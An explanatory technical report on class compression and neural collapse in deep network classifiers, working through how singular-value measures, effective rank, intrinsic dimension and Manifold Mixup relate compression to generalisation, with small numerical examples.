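# Does compressing each class's representation improve generalisation in deep networks?

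## What it means to compress a class inside a network

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, for instance photographs into cats, dogs and ships. Each layer of the network turns the numbers it receives into new numbers, and the last layer produces one score per class. After training, the numbers that reach the last layer are often nearly the same for every input of one class, even where the inputs themselves look different. Researchers call this the compression of a class. They disagree about how it relates to generalisation, the ability of a network to perform well on inputs it was not trained on. Compression may help, it may merely accompany a good fit to the training data, or it may discard information that later tasks need. Part of the dispute is about words, since papers use "flat" and "generalise" for several different things.

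### From one image to a cloud of points

A photograph of a cat from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so the network receives 3,072 numbers. ResNet18, a common image network, reduces them over its layers to a vector of 512 numbers. That vector is the image's representation at the penultimate layer, the last hidden layer before the class scores. Every earlier layer has its own representation of the image, but most of the literature is about this one.

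The final layer computes $z = Wh + b$, where $h$ is the representation, $W$ has one row of 512 weights per class, and $b$ has one constant per class. The network's label is the class with the highest score in $z$. A difference between two photographs that does not change $h$ therefore cannot change the label.

A vector of 512 numbers is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training photographs of cats, and together they give a cloud of 5,000 points, the class-conditional representation of "cat". The centre of the cloud is the class mean, $\mu_c$. The average of all the class means is the global mean, $\mu_G$ (assuming equally many examples per class). Two averages then describe the layout:

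- Within-class variance is the average squared distance of the points from the mean of their own class, $\|h - \mu_c\|^2$.
- Between-class variance is the average squared distance of the class means from the global mean, $\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|^2$.

The within-class and between-class variances add up to the total variance of all the points. Each also has a corresponding covariance matrix ($\Sigma_W$ within classes, $\Sigma_B$ between them), which records how much spread there is in each direction.

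### Fewer directions, or less spread

Suppose the penultimate layer has three units and there are three classes, with means at (4, 1, 1) for cats, (1, 4, 1) for dogs and (1, 1, 4) for ships. The global mean is (2, 2, 2), and the between-class variance is 6.

The cat class can take different shapes around the same mean, (4, 1, 1). Suppose six cat photographs land one unit from the mean, one in each direction along each axis, at (5, 1, 1), (3, 1, 1), (4, 2, 1), (4, 0, 1), (4, 1, 2) and (4, 1, 0). This class spreads in all directions. Without the last two points it lies in a plane, and with only the first two it lies on a line. If every photograph lands on the mean, the class has shrunk to a point.

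| Shape of the cat class | Variance along each axis | Within-class variance |
|---|---|---|
| Spread in all directions | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1 |
| In a plane | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1 |
| On a line | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| At a point | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The plane and the line use fewer directions than the full cloud, but their within-class variance is no smaller. Halving every distance in the six-point cloud cuts the variance to 1/4 but leaves all three directions in equal use. "Compression" can therefore mean a loss of directions or a loss of spread, and either can happen without the other. Both reach their limit only at the single point. In real networks the variance in a direction seldom reaches exactly zero, so researchers use singular values to judge how many directions count.

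The size of the within-class variance means little by itself, because doubling every representation and halving the final weights would quadruple it without changing the network's scores. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) therefore divides the within-class variance by the between-class variance. If all three classes in the example have the same spread as the cats, this ratio is 1/6. The review *Neural Collapse* (Kothapalli, 2022) instead uses $\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, where $K$ is the number of classes, tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and † marks a kind of inverse. This formula compares the two variances direction by direction and ignores any direction in which the class means do not differ.

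That can change the result. The three class means in the example all lie in a plane at right angles to the direction (1, 1, 1). If each class varied only along (1, 1, 1), Hui and colleagues' ratio would still be positive, while Kothapalli's measure would be zero. Movement along that direction changes a point's squared distance from every class mean by the same amount, so it never changes which mean is nearest. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) uses this distinction to define a form of collapse that is required only along the directions that affect a decision.

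A network can classify correctly without this shrinking. All six cats in the spread-out cloud are nearer to the cat mean than to the other two means, so a network that picks the nearest mean labels them all correctly.

### Neural collapse

The most studied form of compression is neural collapse, which Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) described in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The terminal phase begins when a network first labels all its training examples correctly. In practice, they start the phase at 99.9% accuracy, or 99.6% for the large ImageNet dataset, because some of the labels in these datasets are wrong. Training can continue past that point because the loss, the number that training drives down, is still above zero and can fall further as the network becomes more confident in its correct answers.

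The pattern has four properties, which Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) write in roughly the following form in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*. Here $C$ is the number of classes, $w_c$ is the row of final weights for class $c$, and an arrow means "approaches as training continues".

- NC1, variability collapse: each training example's representation moves to its class mean, $h_{i,c} \to \mu_c$. The within-class variance goes to zero.
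- NC2, simplex arrangement: seen from the global mean, the class means become equally long, $\|\mu_c - \mu_G\| - \|\mu_{c'} - \mu_G\| \to 0$, and the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-\frac{1}{C-1}$.
- NC3, self-duality: the weights for a class come to point the same way as its mean, $\frac{w_c}{\|w_c\|} - \frac{\mu_c - \mu_G}{\|\mu_c - \mu_G\|} \to 0$.
- NC4, nearest class centre: the network's choice comes to agree with the rule "pick the class whose mean is closest", $\arg\max_c (w_c \cdot h + b_c) \to \arg\min_c \|h - \mu_c\|$.

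The arrangement in NC2 is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. With three classes, the cosine is −1/2, an angle of 120 degrees, so the means form an equilateral triangle around the global mean. The means in the example already have this arrangement. Subtracting the global mean, (2, 2, 2), gives (2, −1, −1), (−1, 2, −1) and (−1, −1, 2). Each has squared length 6 and each pair has inner product −3, so the cosine is −3/6 = −1/2. The means of two classes are on opposite sides of the global mean, those of four form a tetrahedron, and those of ten are about 96 degrees apart. No wider equal spacing is possible. If $C$ unit vectors all meet at the same angle $\theta$, the squared length of their sum is $C + C(C-1)\cos\theta$. This cannot be negative, so $\cos\theta$ cannot be less than $-1/(C-1)$.

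The example also shows why NC4 holds when the other properties do. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, −1) for cat, (−1, 2, −1) for dog and (−1, −1, 2) for ship, in line with NC3, and the constants $b$ are equal. A new photograph with representation (3, 2, 1) scores 3 for cat, 0 for dog and −3 for ship, before adding $b$. Its squared distances from the three means are 2, 8 and 14. Ranking the classes from highest score to lowest gives the same order as ranking them from nearest mean to farthest. With this arrangement, the two rankings agree for any representation.

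Neural collapse is a matter of degree. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) notes that its properties appear before the terminal phase and strengthen gradually through it. NC1 describes the training examples (train collapse), and whether unseen examples also gather at the class means (test collapse) is a separate question. Neural collapse is also unrelated to "model collapse", which *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes as the failure of generative models trained on their own output.

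### Three things that can be flat

*Manifold Mixup* (Verma, Lamb and colleagues, 2018) uses "flattening" to mean that a class loses directions of significant variance, and this report uses the word in the same way. In the example, the cats flatten when they move from the full cloud into a plane, onto a line or, in the extreme case, to a single point.

A flat singular value spectrum is nearly the opposite of compression. The spectrum is a sorted list of numbers that measure how strongly a set of points extends along each of its principal directions, and it is flat when the numbers are about equal. Among the shapes in the table, the full cloud has the flattest spectrum and the line has the steepest. *On 1/n neural representation and robustness* (Nassar, Sokol and colleagues, 2020) produces a flat spectrum by whitening a hidden layer, which means transforming its activations so that every direction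 has the same variance. *Whitening Consistently Improves Self-Supervised Learning* (2024) treats a quickly falling spectrum as a sign that the features would fit into a space of few dimensions.

It also matters whether the spectrum is computed for each class or over all inputs together, as Nassar and colleagues do. Under full neural collapse, each class has no variance while the class means spread evenly over $C-1$ directions, so the classes can be flattened even when the overall spectrum is even over those directions. The term "flattening" is still used loosely. *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers* (2026), a paper on image generators, uses it for whitening image patches and, in the same appendix, for rearranging an array of numbers into a matrix.

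A flat minimum is defined in terms of a network's weights, not its representations. Training looks for weights at which the loss is low. The minimum it finds is flat if the weights can change somewhat without raising the loss much, and sharp if they cannot. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) quote Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's older definition of a flat minimum as "a large connected region in weight space where the error ...". The flat minima hypothesis is the conjecture that such minima generalise better. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) treats it as one of two assumptions behind a common explanation of why deep networks work.

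This flatness is awkward to measure. In a network with the usual rectifier units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, one can multiply a layer's weights by 10 and divide the next layer's by 10 without changing any prediction. But Dinh and colleagues show that this rescaling makes the curvature of the loss a hundred times smaller along the first layer's weights and a hundred times greater along the second's. *Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (Han, Adilova and colleagues, 2025) uses a "relative flatness" that this rescaling does not affect, and measures it separately from neural collapse.

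### Four things "generalise" can mean

In the textbook sense, generalisation means success on new examples of the same classes, drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Han and colleagues express it as a gap, the expected loss over the whole distribution minus the average loss on the training set. A small gap doesn't guarantee high accuracy, because a network that guesses at random on both old and new examples has almost no gap. When the training loss is close to zero, as it is late in the terminal phase, the gap nearly equals the loss on new examples.

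Some authors use "generalisation" to mean accuracy on shifted inputs, where the classes stay the same but the images change through noise, corruption, or what Verma and colleagues call novel deformations.

Others ask whether the representation is useful for classes that were absent from training, which is called transfer. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, freeze a network trained on ImageNet and fit a new classifier on its penultimate layer to recognise, for example, foods, cars or flowers. Roth, Milbich and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Training Strategies and Generalization Performance in Deep Metric Learning*, study networks that learn distances between images. They train on the first 100 classes of a 200-class bird benchmark, test on the rest, and call success on the unseen classes "generalization". Harun,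 Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, call performance on new classes "OOD generalization" (OOD means out-of-distribution), and note that earlier work used the term for images of the training classes from a shifted distribution.

Su and colleagues define adversarial robustness as the ability to withstand adversarial modifications of the input without an effective drop in performance. An attacker computes a change, often too small for a person to notice, that pushes the image towards a wrong label. Any claim of robustness depends on how strong the attack is. Verma and colleagues discuss only robustness to single-step attacks, and warn against confusing it with full robustness, which would require the decision boundary to move away from the data in every direction.

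### Four views

Four views of class compression run through the literature. They are not all rivals, since they partly concern different kinds of generalisation.

- Verma and colleagues hold that flatter classes generalise better, and design their training method to produce them.
- For Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, and for the textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, each class should have a small subspace of its own and vary as much as possible inside it.
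- Hui and colleagues regard neural collapse as mainly a result of optimisation on the training set, with an unclear connection to generalisation.
- According to Kornblith and colleagues and Roth and colleagues, strong compression can discard information that a network would need to tell new classes apart.

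## How compression is measured from singular values

A real class has thousands of points in hundreds of dimensions, which is hard to picture, so researchers summarise its shape with a few numbers, most of which come from its singular values. These numbers measure different things, and some can change even when the shape of the class does not.

### The singular values of one class

The representations of one class form a matrix $H$, with one row per example and one column per unit. For the CIFAR-10 cats in ResNet18's penultimate layer, $H$ has 5,000 rows and 512 columns. The singular value decomposition factors $H$ as $USV^{\top}$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions. The diagonal of $S$ holds the singular values, $\sigma_1 \geq \sigma_2 \geq \dots$, one per direction, and $U$ describes where each example lies along those directions.

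The points extend furthest along the first direction. The squares of their distances along it add up to $\sigma_1^2$, and no other direction gives a larger total. Each later direction gives the largest total of any direction at right angles to all the earlier ones.

These distances are measured from the origin. To measure them from the class mean instead, one subtracts that mean from every row before the decomposition. Then $\sigma_i^2/n$ is the variance along direction $i$, where $n$ is the number of examples, and these variances add up to the total variance of the class around its mean.

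Subtracting the mean matters a great deal. The six cats around (4, 1, 1) spread equally in all directions, and with the mean subtracted their singular values are 1.41, 1.41 and 1.41. Without the subtraction they are 10.49, 1.41 and 1.41, which makes the class look thin even though it is round. The first singular value is large because the class lies far from the origin, and its direction runs roughly from the origin to the cats. The mean contributes 108 of its squared value of 110, and the differences between cats contribute only 2.

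Verma and colleagues describe their analysis as "SVD on the class-specific representations", which could mean either version. To compare largest singular values between papers, readers need to know which version each paper used.

### Three spectra

Suppose a layer has four units, and three classes with equally many examples have these singular values after subtraction of the mean:

- A = (10, 1, 1, 1)
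- B = (5, 5, 5, 5)
- C = (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)

A and B have almost the same within-class variance, since their squared singular values add up to 103 and 100, but nearly all of A's variance lies in one direction. C is A with every distance divided by ten.

Two of the formulas below use each direction's share of the total. This share is $p_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$ when computed from the singular values, and $q_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ when computed from their squares, which makes it a share of the variance.

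| Measure | Formula | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | $\sigma_1$ | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum of the rest | $\sum_{i \geq 2} \sigma_i$ | 3 | 15 | 0.3 |
| Participation ratio | $(\sum \sigma_i^2)^2 / \sum \sigma_i^4$ | 1.06 | 4 | 1.06 |
| Effective rank, squared values | $\exp(-\sum q_i \ln q_i)$ | 1.18 | 4 | 1.18 |
| Effective rank, plain values | $\exp(-\sum p_i \ln p_i)$ | 2.21 | 4 | 2.21 |
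| Stable rank | $\sum \sigma_i^2 / \sigma_1^2$ | 1.03 | 4 | 1.03 |

### The scale problem

Verma and colleagues use the first two measures in the table, the largest singular value of each class and the sum of the others. They interpret a fall in the sum as flattening. This interpretation is correct for the change from B to A, where the sum drops from 15 to 3 because three directions have lost most of their variance.

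The sum also drops between A and C, from 3 to 0.3, but the singular values keep the same proportions. All the activations are ten times smaller, and the next layer's weights can cancel that change. A training method that shrinks activations would therefore lower the sum without flattening anything. The number of examples affects the sum too, because having four times as many photographs from the same class doubles every singular value.

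Dividing the sum by the largest singular value removes both problems. The result is 0.3 for A, 3 for B and 0.3 for C. Verma and colleagues report both the sum and the largest singular value, so readers can do this division.

The remaining measures in the table are already ratios, so they give A and C the same value. They can detect when a class loses directions, but not when its spread shrinks uniformly. For example, if a class shrinks from A to C while all the class means stay fixed, it becomes far more compact relative to its distance from the other classes. This is the kind of compression that neural collapse describes, but the participation ratio stays at 1.06.

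### Counting directions

The participation ratio and related measures are soft counts. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every singular value above zero, however small, so it would be 4 for all three spectra. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) explain the advantage of the participation ratio in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*. When all the nonzero variances are equal, the participation ratio is exactly the number of them, and adding one tiny variance barely changes it but raises the rank by one.

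Roy and Vetterli proposed effective rank, which is $e$ raised to the entropy of the singular values' shares of their sum. Entropy measures how evenly the sum is divided. For A, the shares are 10/13, 1/13, 1/13 and 1/13, so the entropy is 0.79 and the effective rank is about 2.21. If the singular values are squared first, the largest share rises to 100/103 and the effective rank falls to 1.18. Papers use the same name for both versions. *OpticalRec* (2026), a paper on recommendation systems, uses the unsquared values, while *Toward Better Geometric Representations for Molecule Generative Models* (2026) subtracts the mean and uses squared values.

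*LAYERSCOPE* (2026), a study of video and multimodal models, computes a measure of each type. RankMe uses the unsquared singular values without subtracting the mean. Covariance effective rank subtracts the mean, rescales each unit to equal variance and uses the squared singular values. For the six cats, RankMe would be 1.94 and the covariance effective rank would be 3.

Stable rank, one of several effective ranks listed in *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022), is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) builds effective ranks from Hill's effective number, $(\sum q_i^s)^{1/(1-s)}$, where $q_i$ is each value's share of the total and a smaller $s$ gives small singular values more influence. The formula gives the ordinary rank as $s$ approaches 0, the entropy-based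 effective rank as $s$ approaches 1, the participation ratio at $s = 2$, and the stable rank as $s$ grows without limit. For A, using squared singular values, these are 4, 1.18, 1.06 and 1.03. The participation ratio never exceeds the entropy-based rank of the same shares, as *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) also notes.

The choice matters most when one direction dominates. If A lost two of its small directions and became (10, 1, 0, 0), its participation ratio would fall only from 1.06 to 1.02, while its plain effective rank would fall from 2.21 to 1.36. A researcher checking whether small directions have disappeared would hardly notice their loss from the participation ratio.

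### Spectral decay

Roth and colleagues measure compression as the distance of the spectrum from a perfectly even one. They divide each singular value by the total, as in $p_i$ above, and take the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the uniform distribution over $D$ directions and these shares:

$$\rho = \mathrm{KL}(\mathcal{U}_D \,\|\, p) = \sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{D} \ln \frac{1/D}{p_i}$$

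An even spectrum has $\rho = 0$, and higher values mean more compression. The formula gives 0.60 for A, 0 for B and 0.60 for C when applied to all four singular values.

But Roth and colleagues leave out the largest singular value because it can obscure the other directions. Without it, A becomes (1, 1, 1), B becomes (5, 5, 5) and C becomes (0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Each is even, so $\rho = 0$ for all three. In this form, the measure describes only how evenly the remaining variance is spread, so it doesn't distinguish A from B, although every count in the table does.

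$\rho$ is also very sensitive to the smallest singular values. The formula weights every direction equally, and the logarithm grows without limit as a direction's share approaches zero. With all four values included, the spectrum (5, 5, 5, 0.0001) has $\rho = 2.42$, four times the figure for A, even though it has three strong directions (an effective rank of 3) and A has one. If the last value were exactly zero, $\rho$ would be infinite.

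Roth and colleagues compute $\rho$ over all the training examples together, because the unseen classes they test on can be embedded anywhere in the space. This means $\rho$ combines the spread within classes with the spread between them. In an appendix, they also average the spectra of the individual classes.

### Measures that compare classes

Kothapalli's measure of NC1, $\frac{1}{K}\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger})$, takes into account where the other classes are, which a class's own spectrum does not. In the example of cats, dogs and ships, each class has variance 1/3 in every direction. The class means have variance 3 in each of the two directions along which they differ, and none in the third. The pseudoinverse turns each 3 into 1/3 and leaves the zero unchanged. The trace is therefore 2 × 1/3 × 1/3, or 2/9, and dividing by three classes gives 2/27, about 0.07. In *Topological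 Neural Collapse* (Enbar-Salo and Rocha Neto, 2026), the measure's average value in the last hidden layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10 fell from 21.3 before training to 0.034 at the end.

NC1 distinguishes between the two ways of getting from A to C. It stays the same when all activations, including the class means, shrink tenfold, but falls by a factor of 100 when only the spread within classes shrinks tenfold.

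The inverse is a weakness of this measure. In *Quantifying the Variability Collapse of Neural Networks*, Xu and Liu (2023) trained a ResNet50 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, whose means can differ in at most 999 directions. In the direction where the means differed least, the between-class variance was only about 0.002, so the inverse multiplies any within-class variance there by about 500. Software usually drops directions whose between-class variance is below some threshold, so the result depends on the threshold.

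Xu and Liu propose dividing by the total variance $\Sigma_T$, which is larger and more even. Their Variability Collapse Index is $1 - \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_T^{\dagger}\Sigma_B)/\mathrm{rank}(\Sigma_B)$, which is 0 at full collapse. In the example, differences between classes make up 90% of the variance in both relevant directions, so the index is 0.1. Applying an invertible linear transformation to the representations doesn't change the index. Xu and Liu consider this invariance essential for studying transfer, since a newly fitted linear classifier can undo such a transformation.

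Class separation, the measure that Kornblith and colleagues use, works with angles. The cosine distance between two representations is one minus the cosine of the angle between them, seen from the origin. Averaging it over pairs from the same class gives $\bar{d}_{\text{within}}$, and averaging it over pairs from all classes gives $\bar{d}_{\text{total}}$. Then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\bar{d}_{\text{within}}}{\bar{d}_{\text{total}}}.$$

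For the cats, dogs and ships, the averages are 0.036 and 0.357, and $R^2$ is 0.90. The maximum, 1, means that all members of each class point in the same direction, though they may be far apart. For example, representations at (4, 1, 1) and (8, 2, 2) are 4.2 apart, further than any two of the six cats, but their cosine distance is zero. Kornblith and colleagues show that, for classes of equal size, $1 - R^2$ is the within-class variance as a share of the total after every representation is rescaled to length one. So $R^2$ and NC1 can give different results for a network in which members of the same class differ mainly in length.

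### When the class is curved

All these measures use straight directions, so they can make a simple class look complex if it is curved. Suppose the cat photographs differ only in the angle $t$ of the camera, and the layer maps each angle to the point $(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t)$. One number determines each photograph, so the class is a closed curve. But the curve varies equally in all four dimensions, so fifty photographs at evenly spaced angles have singular values (5, 5, 5, 5), the same as spectrum B. Adding $\cos 3t$, $\sin 3t$ and so on would raise the effective rank without limit, and the class would still be a curve.

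Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to describe the points locally, which here is one. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) contrasts it with principal component analysis, which finds a single linear rank for the whole dataset. The most common estimator in this literature is TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018). It uses only the distances from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, $r_1$ and $r_2$, so the density of points has to be roughly constant only over a very small region.

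The idea is that volume grows faster with distance in higher dimensions. Draw a ball around a point that just reaches its second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is somewhere inside, with every position equally likely. In $d$ dimensions, a ball with half the radius has $1/2^d$ of the volume, so this is the chance that the nearest neighbour is less than half as far away as the second. More generally, the chance that the ratio $r_2/r_1$ exceeds some value $\mu$ is $\mu^{-d}$. If $F(\mu)$ is the fraction of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$, then

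$$d = -\frac{\ln(1 - F(\mu))}{\ln \mu}.$$

*Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) describes estimating $d$ by computing the ratio for every point, plotting $-\ln(1 - F(\mu))$ against $\ln \mu$, and fitting a straight line through the origin. The slope is the estimate. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut that uses only the median ratio, where $F$ is 0.5 and so $d = \ln 2 / \ln \mu$. A median ratio of 2 means one dimension, 1.41 means two, and 1.07 means ten.

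TwoNN would give about 1 for photographs at random angles. It fails for the fifty evenly spaced ones because each point's two nearest neighbours are equally far away, so every ratio is 1 and the formula divides by zero. Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) show the same failure in *IDEST* with up to 200 evenly spaced points on a helix. They prefer an estimator based on the shortest network of lines that connects all the points, which correctly gives 1.

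Noise and stretching in real representations can also distort the estimated dimension. Noise pushes points off the curve in every direction, and in a simulation by Chun and colleagues it made TwoNN's estimate much too high. Stretching lowers the estimate. If one coordinate is much longer than the others, neighbours lie mostly along it and the class appears one-dimensional, as *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) points out. A later layer that shortened this coordinate would then seem to add dimensions.

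Schulte and Rügamer (2026) raise a more general objection in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*. Almost all network layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor, so they cannot turn a curve into a surface or otherwise raise the true intrinsic dimension. Yet the estimates rise in the early layers of many networks, including for single ImageNet classes in a ResNet-34. Schulte and Rügamer find that the estimates instead closely follow the entropy of the spectrum. If so, TwoNN is a less independent check on effective rank than its derivation suggests.

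*Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds* (2023) measures curvature across the layers of a ResNet18, along with the TwoNN estimate of intrinsic dimension and the linear dimension (the number of principal components that explain 90% of the variance). It concludes that curvature and dimension need not be correlated.

### What each measure ignores

In this table, a measure "ignores" a property if changing only that property leaves the measure unchanged. "Pooled" means computed over all classes together.

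| Measure | Overall scale | Class labels | Curvature | Top direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value, per class | counts | count | counts | counts |
| Sum of the rest, per class | counts | count | counts | ignored |
| Participation ratio, effective rank, stable rank | ignored | ignored if pooled | counts | counts |
| Spectral decay without the largest value, pooled | ignored | ignored | counts | ignored |
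| NC1 | ignored | count | counts | ignored if the class means do not differ along it |
| Class separation | ignored | count | counts | counts |
| TwoNN | ignored | ignored if pooled | ignored | ignored in theory |

### Too few examples

The number of examples limits every count of directions. After the mean is subtracted, $n$ points can span at most $n - 1$ directions. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so each class can span at most 499 of ResNet18's 512 dimensions.

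The soft counts suffer well before that limit. Chun and colleagues find that the usual estimate of the participation ratio follows approximately

$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P} + \frac{1}{Q} + \frac{1}{\text{true value}},$$

where $P$ is the number of inputs and $Q$ the number of units that a researcher has sampled from a larger population. The formula assumes that all these numbers are large. The term with $Q$ matters for brain recordings, but in an artificial network one can observe every unit, so only the inputs remain. A class with a true participation ratio of 200 would then appear to have about 143 with 500 images, and 192 with 5,000. Someone comparing a CIFAR-100 class with a CIFAR-10 class could mistake a shortage of photographs for compression. The error is smallest for classes whose true value is far below the number of examples.

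The bias comes from terms in the calculation that use the same example more than once. Chun and colleagues correct it by averaging only over combinations of different examples. They tested the correction on a Llama 3 language model with sentences in nine languages, treating each language much like a class. With only a tenth of the 483 sentences per language, the uncorrected estimate was far too low but, like the corrected one, rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. Comparisons between layers are therefore fairly safe when every layer receives the same inputs, even if the estimates themselves are wrong.

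## The view that flatter classes generalise better

The case for compression rests mainly on two sets of experiments. Verma and colleagues trained networks with a method designed to flatten classes, and test accuracy rose. Papyan and colleagues kept training ordinary networks after the networks had fitted the training set, and accuracy usually rose while the classes collapsed. Both papers add theory to explain why compression should help, but the experimental evidence is stronger. Neither paper isolates compression as the cause of the higher accuracy.

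### Training on blended activations

Manifold Mixup, Verma and colleagues' method, extends an older one called input mixup. Input mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion, so an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets the label "70% cat, 30% dog". Manifold Mixup can do the same thing at a hidden layer. Each training step has five parts:

1. Pick a layer $k$ at random from a set $S$ of eligible layers. Layer 0 is the input itself, so $S = \{0\}$ is input mixup.
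2. Run two batches of examples, $x$ and $x'$, through the network as far as layer $k$. This gives the activations $g_k(x)$ and $g_k(x')$.
3. Draw a proportion $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Blend the activations into $\lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda) g_k(x')$ and the labels into $\lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'$.
4. Run the blended activations through the remaining layers, $f_k$.
5. Compute the loss against the blended labels and update all the weights, including those before layer $k$.

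The method therefore minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\ell\big(f_k(\lambda g_k(x) + (1-\lambda) g_k(x')),\; \lambda y + (1-\lambda) y'\big)\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on one example and the average runs over pairs of examples, proportions and eligible layers. In practice the second batch is the first one in shuffled order, and a whole batch shares one $k$ and one $\lambda$. The proportion comes from a Beta($\alpha, \alpha$) distribution. With $\alpha = 1$ all proportions are equally likely, and with $\alpha = 2$ near-even blends are more common.

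The fifth step makes flattening possible. Its updates reach the layers before $k$, so training can rearrange the representations until their blends become easier to label. Input mixup has no layers before the blend, which means training cannot rearrange the pixels being blended.

### Why blended labels flatten a class

Suppose a layer has a single unit. Two cat photographs land at 0 and 2, and two dog photographs land at 4 and 6. An equal blend of the cat at 2 and the dog at 4 lands at 3, with the label "50% dog". A blend of one part the cat at 0 and three parts the dog at 4 also lands at 3, but its label is "75% dog". A blend of three parts the cat at 2 and one part the dog at 6 lands at 3 too, with the label "25% dog". The later layers receive 3 each time and can return only one answer, so some of these blends will always add to the loss.

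The conflict disappears if all the cats are at 0 and all the dogs are at 4. It also disappears if the layer has a second unit and the members of each class differ only in that unit, with cats at (0, 0) and (0, 2) and dogs at (4, 0) and (4, 2). Every cat–dog blend whose first coordinate is 3 is then 75% dog, whatever its second coordinate. So training on blended labels penalises variation within a class only in directions that lead towards other classes.

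### What the theorem allows

Verma and colleagues formalise this intuition as a theorem. If the mixing layer has at least $d - 1$ units, where $d$ is the number of classes, the training loss can reach zero with the later layers acting as a linear function. To prove this, they place every example of a class at one point and choose a linear function that maps each point to its class's label. A linear function maps a blend of two points to the same blend of their labels, so it predicts the label of every blended example exactly.

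In the example with cats, dogs and ships whose means are at (4, 1, 1), (1, 4, 1) and (1, 1, 4), the function $(2h_1 - h_2 - h_3 + 3)/9$ equals 1 at the cat mean and 0 at the other two. Halfway between cats and dogs, at (2.5, 2.5, 1), it equals 0.5, matching the blended label. It still equals 1 at (5, 2, 2), because adding the same amount to all three activations doesn't change its value. Cats can therefore spread out along the direction (1, 1, 1) without adding to the loss. A cat at (5, 1, 1) would score 1.22 and add to the loss.

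In general, the corollary allows each class to vary in $\dim(\mathcal{H}) - d + 1$ directions at zero loss, which gives one direction in the example. With ten classes and a layer of 512 units, each class can vary in 503 directions, so the corollary removes only nine, or less than 2%. With the hundred classes of CIFAR-100, it removes 99 and leaves 413. The formula implies that a wider layer loses a smaller share of its directions, which contradicts Verma and colleagues' claim that in larger layers most directions will be empty within a class. The hidden layers they mixed in their CIFAR experiments have tens of thousands of activations per image.

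The proof also doesn't establish whether a network must flatten its classes to reach zero loss. The conflict at the number 3 arose because several blends landed on the same point, but in a layer with three or more units, two lines between randomly placed pairs of points almost never cross. The theorem assumes a network that can compute any function, and such a network could label each line separately, whatever the shape of the classes. The outputs of real networks change more smoothly than that, so lines that pass close to each other still conflict. These conflicts could plausibly push a network to flatten its classes, but the effect depends on how smooth the network is, which the theorem doesn't take into account. The crossing argument is most convincing for the two-unit layers in Verma and colleagues' illustrations, where crossings are hard to avoid.

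The theorem also assumes that a perfect prediction has zero loss. This is true of squared error, but cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is at least 0.69 for a half-and-half label. Fisher, Meng and Papyan (2024) found in *Pushing Boundaries* that the choice of loss also changes the geometry under input mixup. With squared error, the last-layer representation of a blended image was a blend of the two class positions, much like the theorem's linear solution. With cross-entropy, blends of different classes lined up in channels along the decision boundary.

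### Flattening in practice

The theorem is a weak guide to real networks, and the measured spectra matter more. Verma and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and computed the singular values of each class's representations at the first hidden layer. The last column below shows the sum of the smaller values divided by the largest, which removes the overall scale.

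| Training method | Largest singular value | Sum of the rest | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51.73 | 78.67 | 1.52 |
| Weight decay | 33.76 | 73.36 | 2.17 |
| Dropout | 28.83 | 77.47 | 2.69 |
| Input mixup | 33.46 | 66.89 | 2.00 |
| Manifold Mixup | 31.65 | 40.98 | 1.29 |

All four methods reduce the sum, although Verma and colleagues conclude that only Manifold Mixup does. Manifold Mixup reduces it by 48% and input mixup, the next best, by 15%. Manifold Mixup also does best on the ratio, but its ratio is only 15% below the baseline. Much of the fall in the sum therefore accompanies a fall in the largest value, and may reflect only a change in scale. The ratio is a poorer guide to shape if the calculation did not subtract the class means.

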